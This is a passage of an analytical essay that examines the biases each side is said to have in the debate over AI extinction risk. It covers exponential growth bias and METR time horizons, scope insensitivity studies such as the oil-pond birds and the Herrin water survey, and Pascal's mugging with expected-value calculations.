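Several arguments don't depend on these phrases. Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will program better versions of themselves. Newport replies that this avoids the technical question of how they would do it. These are claims about engineering, and a person could hold them without finding superintelligence strange.

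These arguments vary in strength. The lack of a known method is some evidence that superintelligence isn't close. But if nobody knows whether it is possible, the right response is uncertainty, and calling it a "fairy tale" is much more confident than that. Newport can fairly ask how self-improvement would work, but he adds that futurists have been peddling the idea since the 1960s, and an idea's age isn't evidence against it. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he gave the more concrete evidence that the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything beyond basic demonstration programs. That soon went out of date. Understanding AI reported that by February 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. Newport could still say that finishing a long programming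 task is a long way from inventing a new kind of mind.

Newport's best-known comparison also appears in the earlier essay. A speaker at a bioethics conference spends an hour discussing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would demand to know why anyone expects to clone one soon, and would laugh if the speaker had no good answer. Newport thinks Yudkowsky skipped the equivalent question about AI in an interview about his book.

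The comparison contains both an argument and a joke. One can separate them by replacing the dinosaur with a commercial fusion power station, which engineers haven't built either. Nobody would laugh at a lecture on how to regulate fusion, even if the speaker was vague about dates. Newport's demand for evidence still applies to that lecture, but it no longer seems like a decisive objection, so much of its original force must come from the dinosaur.

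A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that human brains work by physical processes, so a machine could in principle run similar algorithms faster and on a larger scale. The researcher added that lectures on fences would be sensible if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and founders of the field warned that it could end in human extinction. Another reader answered that a physical process can be possible and still be out of reach. Brains are physical, so machines should in theory be able to read minds, but that has not made mind-reading imminent. The two readers were now discussing how hard the problem is, and neither needed to call the other's view absurd.

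Newport also explains why people hold the belief, which Alexander says a person must do before dismissing a claim that many people believe. His best guess is that communities devoted to rational thinking spent years asking what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed. When ChatGPT appeared, he suggests, they began asking what would happen *when* one did, and came to see themselves as potential saviours of humanity. This may describe some of them, but it can't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, because a person who had worried for twenty years about a real danger would also have felt vindicated when the technology began to improve.

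### Growth that compounds

Exponential growth bias is a better-tested explanation that concerned writers can give for why some people expect little from AI. It is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it multiplies by a fixed factor in each period. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's classic 1975 experiment, subjects continued rising series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that most subjects took account of only about a fifth of the exponent when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw graphs.

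Timmers and Wagenaar illustrate exponential growth bias with an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each figure is about 2.72 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Someone who used only a fifth of the exponent would multiply by about 1.22 each year and predict roughly 400. Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers will find 22,026 hard to believe. Exponential growth bias leads people to miscalculate the figure, but someone using the absurdity heuristic may calculate it correctly and then reject it because it looks ridiculous.

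Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the classic experiment as a case of flawed research that later events seemed to vindicate. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, also found the bias when they tested 459 students outside the sciences in March 2020, during Switzerland's lockdown. Some students read that a country had 974 cases of a disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day. After 30 days the country would have about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low.

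Other students read that the cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth in different words:

974 × 2¹⁰ = 997,376

Their median guess was 256,000. When the question was how long the disease would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days with either wording, which was exactly right. So the size of the bias depends heavily on how the growth is presented.

During the same weeks, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans perceived the spread of the virus as almost linear. In one experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling every three days. They gave more accurate estimates than the others and supported social distancing more. Few bias explanations are supported by evidence that reducing the error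 changes the opinion attributed to it.

### From the virus to the machines

Since 2025, concerned writers and AI researchers have used Covid as a parallel. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, compared talk of an AI bubble to the early weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though the trend made it obvious. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes the same comparison and adds that something that doubles twice a year grows about a millionfold in a decade.

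The trend they have in mind is usually METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-4's was four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Schonger and Sele's students made smaller errors when growth was described by its doubling time, as it is here, although two-thirds of them still guessed too low. A skeptic who has read METR's findings has therefore seen the trend described in one of the ways that reduce the bias.

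A larger difficulty is that growth in the experiments continues because the experimenter says it does. Timmers and Wagenaar told their subjects to assume that nothing would stop the trend. Nobody can guarantee that about AI, and real growth usually meets a limit. Schonger and Sele acknowledge in a later paper, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens after a steep rise, may be more appropriate for the long run. People who expect a trend to slow down may have learned that from experience, and outside the laboratory they may be right.

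Skeptics explicitly warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that rapid growth will continue. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby who doubles in weight in four months won't keep doubling until college. He expects shortages of energy and chips to slow AI, and suspects that companies build models to do well on the tests. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth was steepest on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the recorded horizons much more closely than METR's did, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself. They also describe continued exponential growth as plausible.

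Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He accepts that every exponential ends but says forecasters keep predicting the end too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. He puts Ge and colleagues first on his list of such errors because of how the next model released compared with their curve.

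For a trend whose causes nobody understands, he suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, it has an even chance of continuing for another seven years. On a standard version of this rule, the chance that it stops within two years is

1 − 7/(7 + 2) ≈ 22%

This rule is for people who know nothing else, and the starting date is partly a matter of choice, as Alexander says himself. His stronger demand is that anyone who predicts an early end should say what will cause it. Marcus tries to do this by citing shortages, and Ge and colleagues try to do it with a model. In their model, gains from training on more data drove the early growth and then levelled off. New methods for training AI models to reason then kept the total rising for a while. Progress would flatten when those methods ran out too, unless someone found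 another breakthrough.

That explanation may be wrong, and later evidence has counted against it. But in the same paper, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about how several S-shaped curves multiply into something that looks exponential, so they are unlikely to have expected a plateau because they could not picture compounding growth.

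## Scope insensitivity and the size of the stakes

Normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic would lower a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, while scope insensitivity would make the catastrophe seem to matter less. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value preventing a harm nearly the same no matter how many people it affects. Someone with this bias could correctly estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, yet feel little more concern than they would about a disaster that killed a thousandth as many people.

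### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Its economists expected the authorities to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people how much they would pay to protect something that has no market price. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether the answers rise with the amount protected. At two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 people filled in questionnaires about migrating birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Some read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 or 200,000.

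The three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, and the median offer was $25 in each. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the method to pass such a simple test. Individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise, but the method fails the test even allowing for that. The true gap between the smallest and largest versions could plausibly be as wide as $37, which would still be an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

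*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) lists similar results. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. The pattern also appears when people are at risk. Britons offered 29% more for a road safety program that prevented three times as many injuries, and in a laboratory study a tenfold increase in lives saved made no difference.

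A flat response can be reasonable. A shopper who cares about the survival of a species rather than about each bird could sensibly offer the same amount in all three versions if even 200,000 deaths would not threaten the species. This defence is harder to make for road injuries.

### The water study and a misplaced zero

Writers concerned about AI risk often also cite a study of drinking water. In the usual account, which Kahneman and colleagues gave and Yudkowsky repeated, the risk of death rose 600-fold while willingness to pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. The dollar figures are right, but the risk rose only about 61-fold, from 0.04 to 2.43 deaths a year per 100,000 people, according to Carson and Mitchell (2000) in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*.

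The study took place in Herrin, an Illinois town of about ten thousand people. Chlorine kills germs in the water but also creates chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer decades later. Interviewers spent half an hour with each of 237 residents, using a diagram that compared this risk with others, such as smoking a certain number of cigarettes. They then asked how much more the resident's household would pay on its water bill for a filter.

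The correction matters to anyone who extrapolates from the study to extinction. As an illustration only, suppose that concern grows as the number of deaths raised to a fixed power *b*:

*b* = ln(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ ln(increase in risk)

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 800 times as many as a disaster that killed 10 million. The table shows how much more concern extinction would evoke.

| Basis | Power *b* | Concern evoked by 800 times as many deaths |
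|---|---|---|
| The 600-fold increase usually quoted | 0.22 | About 4 times as much |
| The actual 61-fold increase | 0.34 | About 10 times as much |
| Carson and Mitchell's curves, fitted to all six risks in the study | 0.36 to 0.63 | About 11 to 67 times as much |

Every row falls far short of 800, but the familiar conclusion that people would care only four times as much is based on a misplaced zero. The first two rows also depend heavily on a few answers, because 87% of the residents asked about the smallest risk would pay nothing to reduce it, which leaves about 16 people to determine the $3.78 average. The residents were also thinking about their own water bills, so their household budgets may have limited their answers regardless of how bad they thought the deaths would be.

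Carson and Mitchell themselves reject the claim that people ignored the size of the risk, but some residents in their data offered less for a larger risk reduction than others did for a smaller one. Each resident considered three reductions. Those for whom a reduction of 1.33 deaths per 100,000 was the largest offered $23.73 for it, while those for whom 2.43 was the smallest offered only $15.23. Carson and Mitchell think residents were bargaining, and overstated the value of the option they wanted the town to choose. A psychologist could answer that people judged each option as large or small by comparison with the other two.

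### A picture, a warm glow or a poor questionnaire

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the bird result to a mental image. Readers picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and their feeling about it determines how much they will pay. The number of birds isn't part of that image, so it has little effect. They think the same process led subjects to ignore the number of engineers when guessing Dick's profession.

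On this account, people give quantity some weight when researchers draw attention to it, but they add where they should multiply. Kahneman and Ritov asked people how much they would give to restore species whose numbers had fallen by various percentages. A steeper decline raised donations by about the same amount for well-loved and unpopular species, whereas multiplying would have produced a larger increase for the well-loved ones.

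A related idea is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each additional death as the total rises. Writers on mass death use this idea most. Yudkowsky cites a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues as evidence that people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount of concern. Going from 10 million deaths to 100 million would then add no more concern than going from 10 to 100. The physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about the destruction of cities with a hundred million dead.

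Another explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They give enough to feel good about having helped, and that amount depends on the giver rather than on how many birds would be saved. In a variant, people have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whenever they are asked about nature. But people gave more for species they liked, which counts against the simplest form of this variant.

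Economists who defend contingent valuation blame scope insensitivity on the questionnaires. Carson and Mitchell found that most of the troubling results came from surveys that described a risk briefly and in bare numbers, often by telephone. They cite an experiment that presented risks in three ways. The amount people offered to pay hardly changed with the size of the risk under one method, changed somewhat under another, and rose almost in proportion under the third. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kahneman and colleagues that the problem is inevitable. They doubt that better questionnaires can overcome such a general feature of human judgment.

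The dispute changed how economists work. In 1993 a US government panel said that surveys of this kind should show that answers respond to the size of the harm. Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, wrote in a foreword to its 2010 second edition that this was still difficult to show. He also pointed out that each shopper in Atlanta saw only one number, whereas buyers in a market can compare what is on offer. Many economists have since moved to surveys in which people choose between several levels of protection, and at least one comparison found that answers to these surveys responded more to quantity.

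So the bias is real but depends heavily on how the stakes are presented. It is probably strongest when someone hears about extinction on its own, as in a headline, and weaker when they compare it with smaller disasters.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

None of these studies asked about the end of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, did so with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes:

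- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. They then judged whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Parfit thought the difference between B and C was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Participants who agreed with him counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

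In the basic version, only 23% of the British participants did. Other groups read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the experiment in the United States.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
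| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterility could have been due to chance, but the rest of the pattern held. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did in the version with a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Even in the basic version, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad.

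The majority's answer, which looks like scope insensitivity, is the one a person would reach by carefully counting deaths. With a population of 8 billion, moving from A to B adds 6.4 billion deaths, and moving from B to C adds 1.6 billion. Anyone who cares only about people now alive should say that the first difference is greater. The second is greater only if one also counts the lives that extinction would prevent, which Nick Bostrom has estimated at 10¹⁶ or more. The two groups disagree about whether to count those possible lives.

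The reminder shows that some people had not thought about the future. But half of the British participants, and most of the Americans, still held the majority view after reading it. The version that described a wonderful future changed more minds, but it also changed the facts, so it can't show that people who answered differently in the basic version had made a mistake.

### Teaching people to multiply

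A follow-up paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), examined why people don't give extinction more priority. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, so the reason wasn't that people thought it impossible. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues, they put preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

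Participants also stated how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median American answer was 30%. A 30% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives, which suggests that participants did not fully account for the number of lives at stake.

Two experiments then tried to correct this. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people, so that the much larger stakes of extinction would stand out. Their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But both groups divided resources between extinction and current problems in almost the same way. In the other experiment, some participants took a 10–15 minute course in calculating expected value. Most could do the exercises afterwards, but neither their thresholds nor their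 priorities changed.

In the first experiment, reducing the supposed error didn't change the opinion. The intervention was brief and may have left much of the insensitivity in place, so the bias could still contribute to it. But Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and they mention values that expected-value reasoning leaves out, such as a stronger duty to relieve present suffering.

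### Which skeptics the charge could fit

Scope insensitivity could explain why someone gives a danger low priority but not, by itself, why they think it improbable. LeCun treats human extinction as unacceptable and argues that AI won't cause it. Making him feel the loss of 8 billion lives more keenly would give him no new reason to expect it. A skeptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can correctly calculate an expected loss of eight of the people now alive and turn to other problems.

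The charge of scope insensitivity is more plausible against someone who grants AI a substantial chance of causing extinction but still ranks it below ordinary harms. Some people who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present problems (the Distraction Argument) may hold this view. Others make the argument because they consider extinction far-fetched, and the charge doesn't apply to them. It does apply to some people who aren't skeptics, such as someone who states a p(doom) of 10% and never thinks about it again.

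Low concern might lead indirectly to a low estimate. A person unmoved by the stakes may never study the evidence, though that would leave them ignorant and not necessarily too optimistic. More strangely, the course in expected value cut the median estimate of extinction from 12% to 5%. Perhaps some participants saw that a high estimate would oblige them to change their priorities, and lowered the estimate instead. If this guess is right, the drop was due to motivated reasoning.

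Concerned writers who accuse skeptics of scope insensitivity also have to apply the charge to AI's benefits. If people can't feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion, they will also undervalue a technology that might cure diseases in billions of people. A skeptic who opposes slowing AI down can therefore accuse concerned writers of the same bias.

### Declining to multiply

Some people understand how many lives are at stake but don't base their judgment on that number alone. They may think that extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die, and that failing to bring someone into existence wrongs nobody. Or they may think that people suffering now have a stronger claim to help than future generations do. Philosophers defend versions of these views, and holding one is not an arithmetical error.

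Yudkowsky describes people who would never hurt a child but who respond to a risk of extinction by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks losses this large trigger a different mode of thinking. That may be true of some people, but the attitude isn't typical. In Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, about 7% of participants said extinction within a century would be good, and roughly a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

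One way to distinguish a moral view from a bias is to check which judgments the view can justify. Refusing to count people who may never exist doesn't justify treating 8 billion deaths as only slightly worse than 10 million. Someone who still does so after seeing the two figures side by side needs a different defence. But someone who fully counts those deaths and leaves out only people who may never exist disagrees with Parfit about ethics, and the bird study is not relevant to that disagreement.

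## Pascal's mugging and small chances of huge losses

Skeptics accuse concerned writers of the opposite of scope insensitivity, giving large numbers too much weight. They say these writers act on a chance too small to deserve it because an AI catastrophe would be so large. The usual name for this mistake is Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by a concerned writer, who presented it as a problem he couldn't solve.

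### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is unimaginably larger still.

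The stranger is almost certainly lying. But anyone who multiplies the number of victims by the probability of the threat can dismiss it only if the probability is low enough to offset the number, and Yudkowsky thought the standard methods wouldn't assign one that low. He had in mind formal versions of Occam's razor, which make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose each extra character in a threat makes it a hundred times less probable. Changing "10⁹ people" to "10⁹⁹ people" adds one character but multiplies the victims by 10⁹⁰, so the expected loss grows by a factor of 10⁸⁸, and the mugger can keep raising it by adding more characters.

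Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with a promise in place of the threat. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, has 10 livres in his wallet, worth as much to him as one happy day. A mugger offers to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. His expected gain is

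(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

so he hands over the wallet. He pays because of principles he has already accepted. He believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, without limit, and he has no aversion to risk.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had a better defence. When the mugger offered to return 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal answered that so large a promise was much harder to believe. This defence works as long as the probability he assigns to a promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promises grow. The mugger later asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal gives up the defence by naming a single figure.

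The mugging differs from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up on earth. Econlib's *A brief essay on The Thoughts of Blaise Pascal* quotes Pascal as writing that where the infinite is at stake, "you must risk the whole". Infinite stakes make the size of the probability irrelevant, since a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite happiness both have infinite value. Critics therefore have an easy reply, which is that a god who rewards only atheists is also possible, and the two infinities cancel out.

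The mugger's stakes are finite, so opposite possibilities cancel only if they are exactly equally probable. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that paying the five dollars was as likely to kill the victims as to save them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. With so many lives at stake, even that slight difference in probability is enough to determine whether to pay.

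### A pint to save humanity

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour constructs a Pascal's mugging from research on existential risk, with no appeal to magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He shows him papers, one of them by Bostrom, that contain estimates that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth. He says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

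Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out later anyway. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the mugger's figure of 200 is too low). But Pascal concedes too much. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would last five more centuries on average, not the ten million the mugger assumes. At a billion lives per century, the pint would be worth five millionths of a life, or about two and a half hours. The mugger's argument requires the risk to fall soon to almost nothing, and Pascal could have asked why he should expect that.

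Before leaving, the mugger tells Pascal that he will now be mugged by everything he does. Driving to one grocery shop might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more irritable. The two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, so a strict maximizer has to guess which shop is less likely to end the world. This is a problem for anyone who maximizes expected value without limit, whatever they think about AI. The same reasoning can even favour the companies that build AI, because, as Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* points out, it applies equally if a beggar offers to bring about a utopia.

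### The charge and the evidence for it

The skeptics' argument runs as follows:

1. The case for giving priority to AI safety multiplies a very small probability by an enormous loss.
2. The same reasoning would require people to pay the mugger.
3. Paying the mugger is unreasonable.
4. So the case for giving priority to AI safety is a bad one.

Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, makes this charge in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. In his example, the mugger claims to be an alien in need of help. If people gave in to such appeals, he argues, con artists would end up with all the world's resources. Cohen would tell the mugger that he is willing to help in principle, but that he must save his money for a real alien and would like some evidence. Someone who maximizes expected value can accept this reason for refusing, because money spent on a bad bet isn't available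 for a better one. By the same reasoning, AI safety projects must show that they are better bets than the alternatives, and some of them might be.

The best textual support for the first premise is a 2013 paper by Bostrom, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It starts from the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth and considers cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point:

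10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. Bostrom then supposes that future minds could run on computers, which allows for 10⁵² lives, gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right, and reduces the risk by only a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The paper gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. A puzzled reader tried to reproduce the calculation in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Correcting the figure doesn't change the argument, because either number far exceeds the good a person could do in any other way. Skeptics can fairly distrust a calculation in which an error of that size doesn't matter.

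Bostrom suggests that one might argue from these sums that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Yampolskiy's appeal to the infinite value of the universe in the 2021 survey is even closer to Pascal's wager. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* openly adopts Pascal's reasoning, with the single added condition that a danger must first be plausible. Secular Solstice therefore goes too far in denying that any major AI safety advocate has argued that the stakes make the odds irrelevant.

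However, Bostrom reports in the same paper that people who have studied the subject typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. The tiny figures in the paper describe how much someone might reduce the risk, not how large the risk is.

### Is the probability really tiny?

Many concerned writers reply that they believe the risk is large. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% for the next decade alone. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work in AI safety about the same period, and they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but mattered anyway because the future is so large.

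People don't normally ignore a 10% chance of disaster. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would be cheap and abundant but would have a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He expects most people would hold off on building it. A skeptic can agree and still deny that the risk from AI is anywhere near 10%.

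This reply answers the first premise for anyone who thinks the whole movement relies on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right. Some skeptics use "Pascal's mugging" loosely to mean that the numbers are guesses with no track record behind them. They object to how people arrive at p(doom), often by multiplying a chain of steps. That objection would apply equally to a p(doom) of 50%, because a large guess is no better supported than a small one.

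Other concerned writers argue that even a small risk can deserve action. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience, and astronomers track asteroids, although the chance that one will destroy civilization this century is perhaps one in a million or less. Few people consider either precaution a case of Pascal's mugging. So a one-in-a-million danger can be worth some effort, and a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a thousand can't dismiss the risk just by calling it Pascalian.

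Engineers have records of engine failures, and astronomers can count craters and asteroids, but an estimate of one in a million for AI might be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Cost matters too, since a simulator session is cheap compared with a treaty that halts a major industry. A skeptic who raises the cost is weighing it against the expected benefit, as expected value requires, and no longer needs the Pascal's mugging argument.

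*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* sets a less demanding limit, objecting to the label for risks above about one in 10,000. It argues that Russian roulette doesn't become acceptable just because the gun has more than ten chambers. It also suggests that people may use the label when a conclusion would oblige them to change their lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a similar reluctance, recalling that part of him resisted studying the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. This explanation attributes bias to skeptics instead, but one person's recollection is weak evidence that it applies to the rest of them.

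### Voters, researchers and rough estimates

A vote in a large election might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, but the result affects tens of millions of people. Few people who consider voting worthwhile think they are victims of Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the case for reducing existential risk isn't fundamentally different. Basic research is similar, since most scientists who look for a cure never find one.

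The comparison can be made with numbers. Someone might believe that there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that people can make it safe if they work harder and start earlier. A team of five might expect to contribute 1% of that success over their careers. Each member's share is then

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.00006

or about 1 in 17,000. All three inputs are guesses. If each is ten times too high, the answer falls to about 1 in 17 million, which is still comparable to the chance of deciding a big election.

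Unlike these researchers, however, voters can roughly estimate the chance of a tie from polls and the number of voters, and they know which candidate their vote will help. A researcher who tries to make AI safer may speed up its development instead. If the chance of doing harm is nearly as large as the chance of doing good, most of the expected benefit disappears, and if the chance of harm is large enough, the researcher should not do the work.

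Another answer accepts that rough estimates deserve less trust. Brennan appeals to the optimizer's curse: people who choose the best-looking of several options tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated. The more speculative the estimates, the larger the likely disappointment. A simple correction multiplies each estimate by

*V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the projects' true effects, which are assumed to centre on zero, and *E* is the variance of the errors in the estimate. Suppose that true effects typically vary by about 10 lives, so *V* is 100. A careful estimate of 20 lives with a typical error of 10 shrinks to 10. A wild estimate of a million lives with a typical error of a million shrinks to one ten-thousandth of a life. Promising more no longer helps the mugger, because a larger claim is less reliable.

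This correction assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which implies that a project almost never saves a million lives. Smallpox vaccination saved far more than that. If a few projects have enormous effects, the discount should be much smaller, and a skeptic who insists on the bell curve has assumed that AI safety work can't be one of those projects.

Brennan informally discounts the extinction risk estimated by people in the field, allowing for groupthink among AI researchers and for physical work being harder to automate than software. Brennan puts the chance of extinction within ten years at "maybe 1%", which is at least ten times lower than their estimates. Brennan still thinks this justifies strict regulation, since people who develop malaria vaccines don't report a 1% chance that their work will kill everyone.

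### The chance of making a difference

All these estimates mix two probabilities, the chance that a catastrophe will happen and the chance that a particular action will prevent it. Thornley (2026) separates them with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is absurdly small, but he protests that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%.

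His protest fails because handing over the wallet would change that 50% only minutely. A high p(doom) therefore doesn't resolve a person's doubt that their own career or donation will matter. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is still high enough, because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same must be true of millions of people who have never influenced a president about anything.

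The reply that p(doom) is too high for this to be a Pascal's mugging works better for a government than for an individual. If the risk is 10%, a large country could plausibly remove a good part of it by regulating its AI companies, and anyone who denies this needs a reason to think the risk is unusually hard to reduce. Skeptics have to address this larger probability of making a difference when they use the mugging argument to oppose regulation, but not when they use it to advise a student against a career in AI safety.

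Even a very small individual chance can have a large expected value without any appeal to future generations. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and one person's work cuts it by one part in ten million, to 9.999999%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected saving is

0.10 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 80 lives

The table sets this beside the other cases, including a stylized one with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives.

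| Case | Chance of making the difference | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians who together cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, an example from Gowers | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion, all now alive | 8 million |
| One person who cuts a 10% risk by one part in ten million | 1 in 100 million | 8 billion, all now alive | 80 |
| The cautious sum by Bostrom | 1 in 100 million | 10¹⁶, nearly all in the future | 100 million |
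| The pint in the dialogue by Balfour | 1 in a quadrillion | 10¹⁶, nearly all in the future | 10 |
| The stylized case | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁴⁰, nearly all in the future | 10²⁰ |

The second and third rows involve the same reduction in risk. Bostrom's "one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth 80 lives to someone who cared only about people now alive, though it sounds like the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

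The stylized case is different because nobody could have evidence for its probability. If the true chance were 10⁻⁴⁰, the expected saving would fall from a hundred billion billion lives to one, and nobody could determine from observation which of the two exponents is right. In the example with 80 lives, a tenfold error in either direction would change the figure to 8 or 800. That is a serious error, but people can debate the estimate by discussing how much a researcher achieves.

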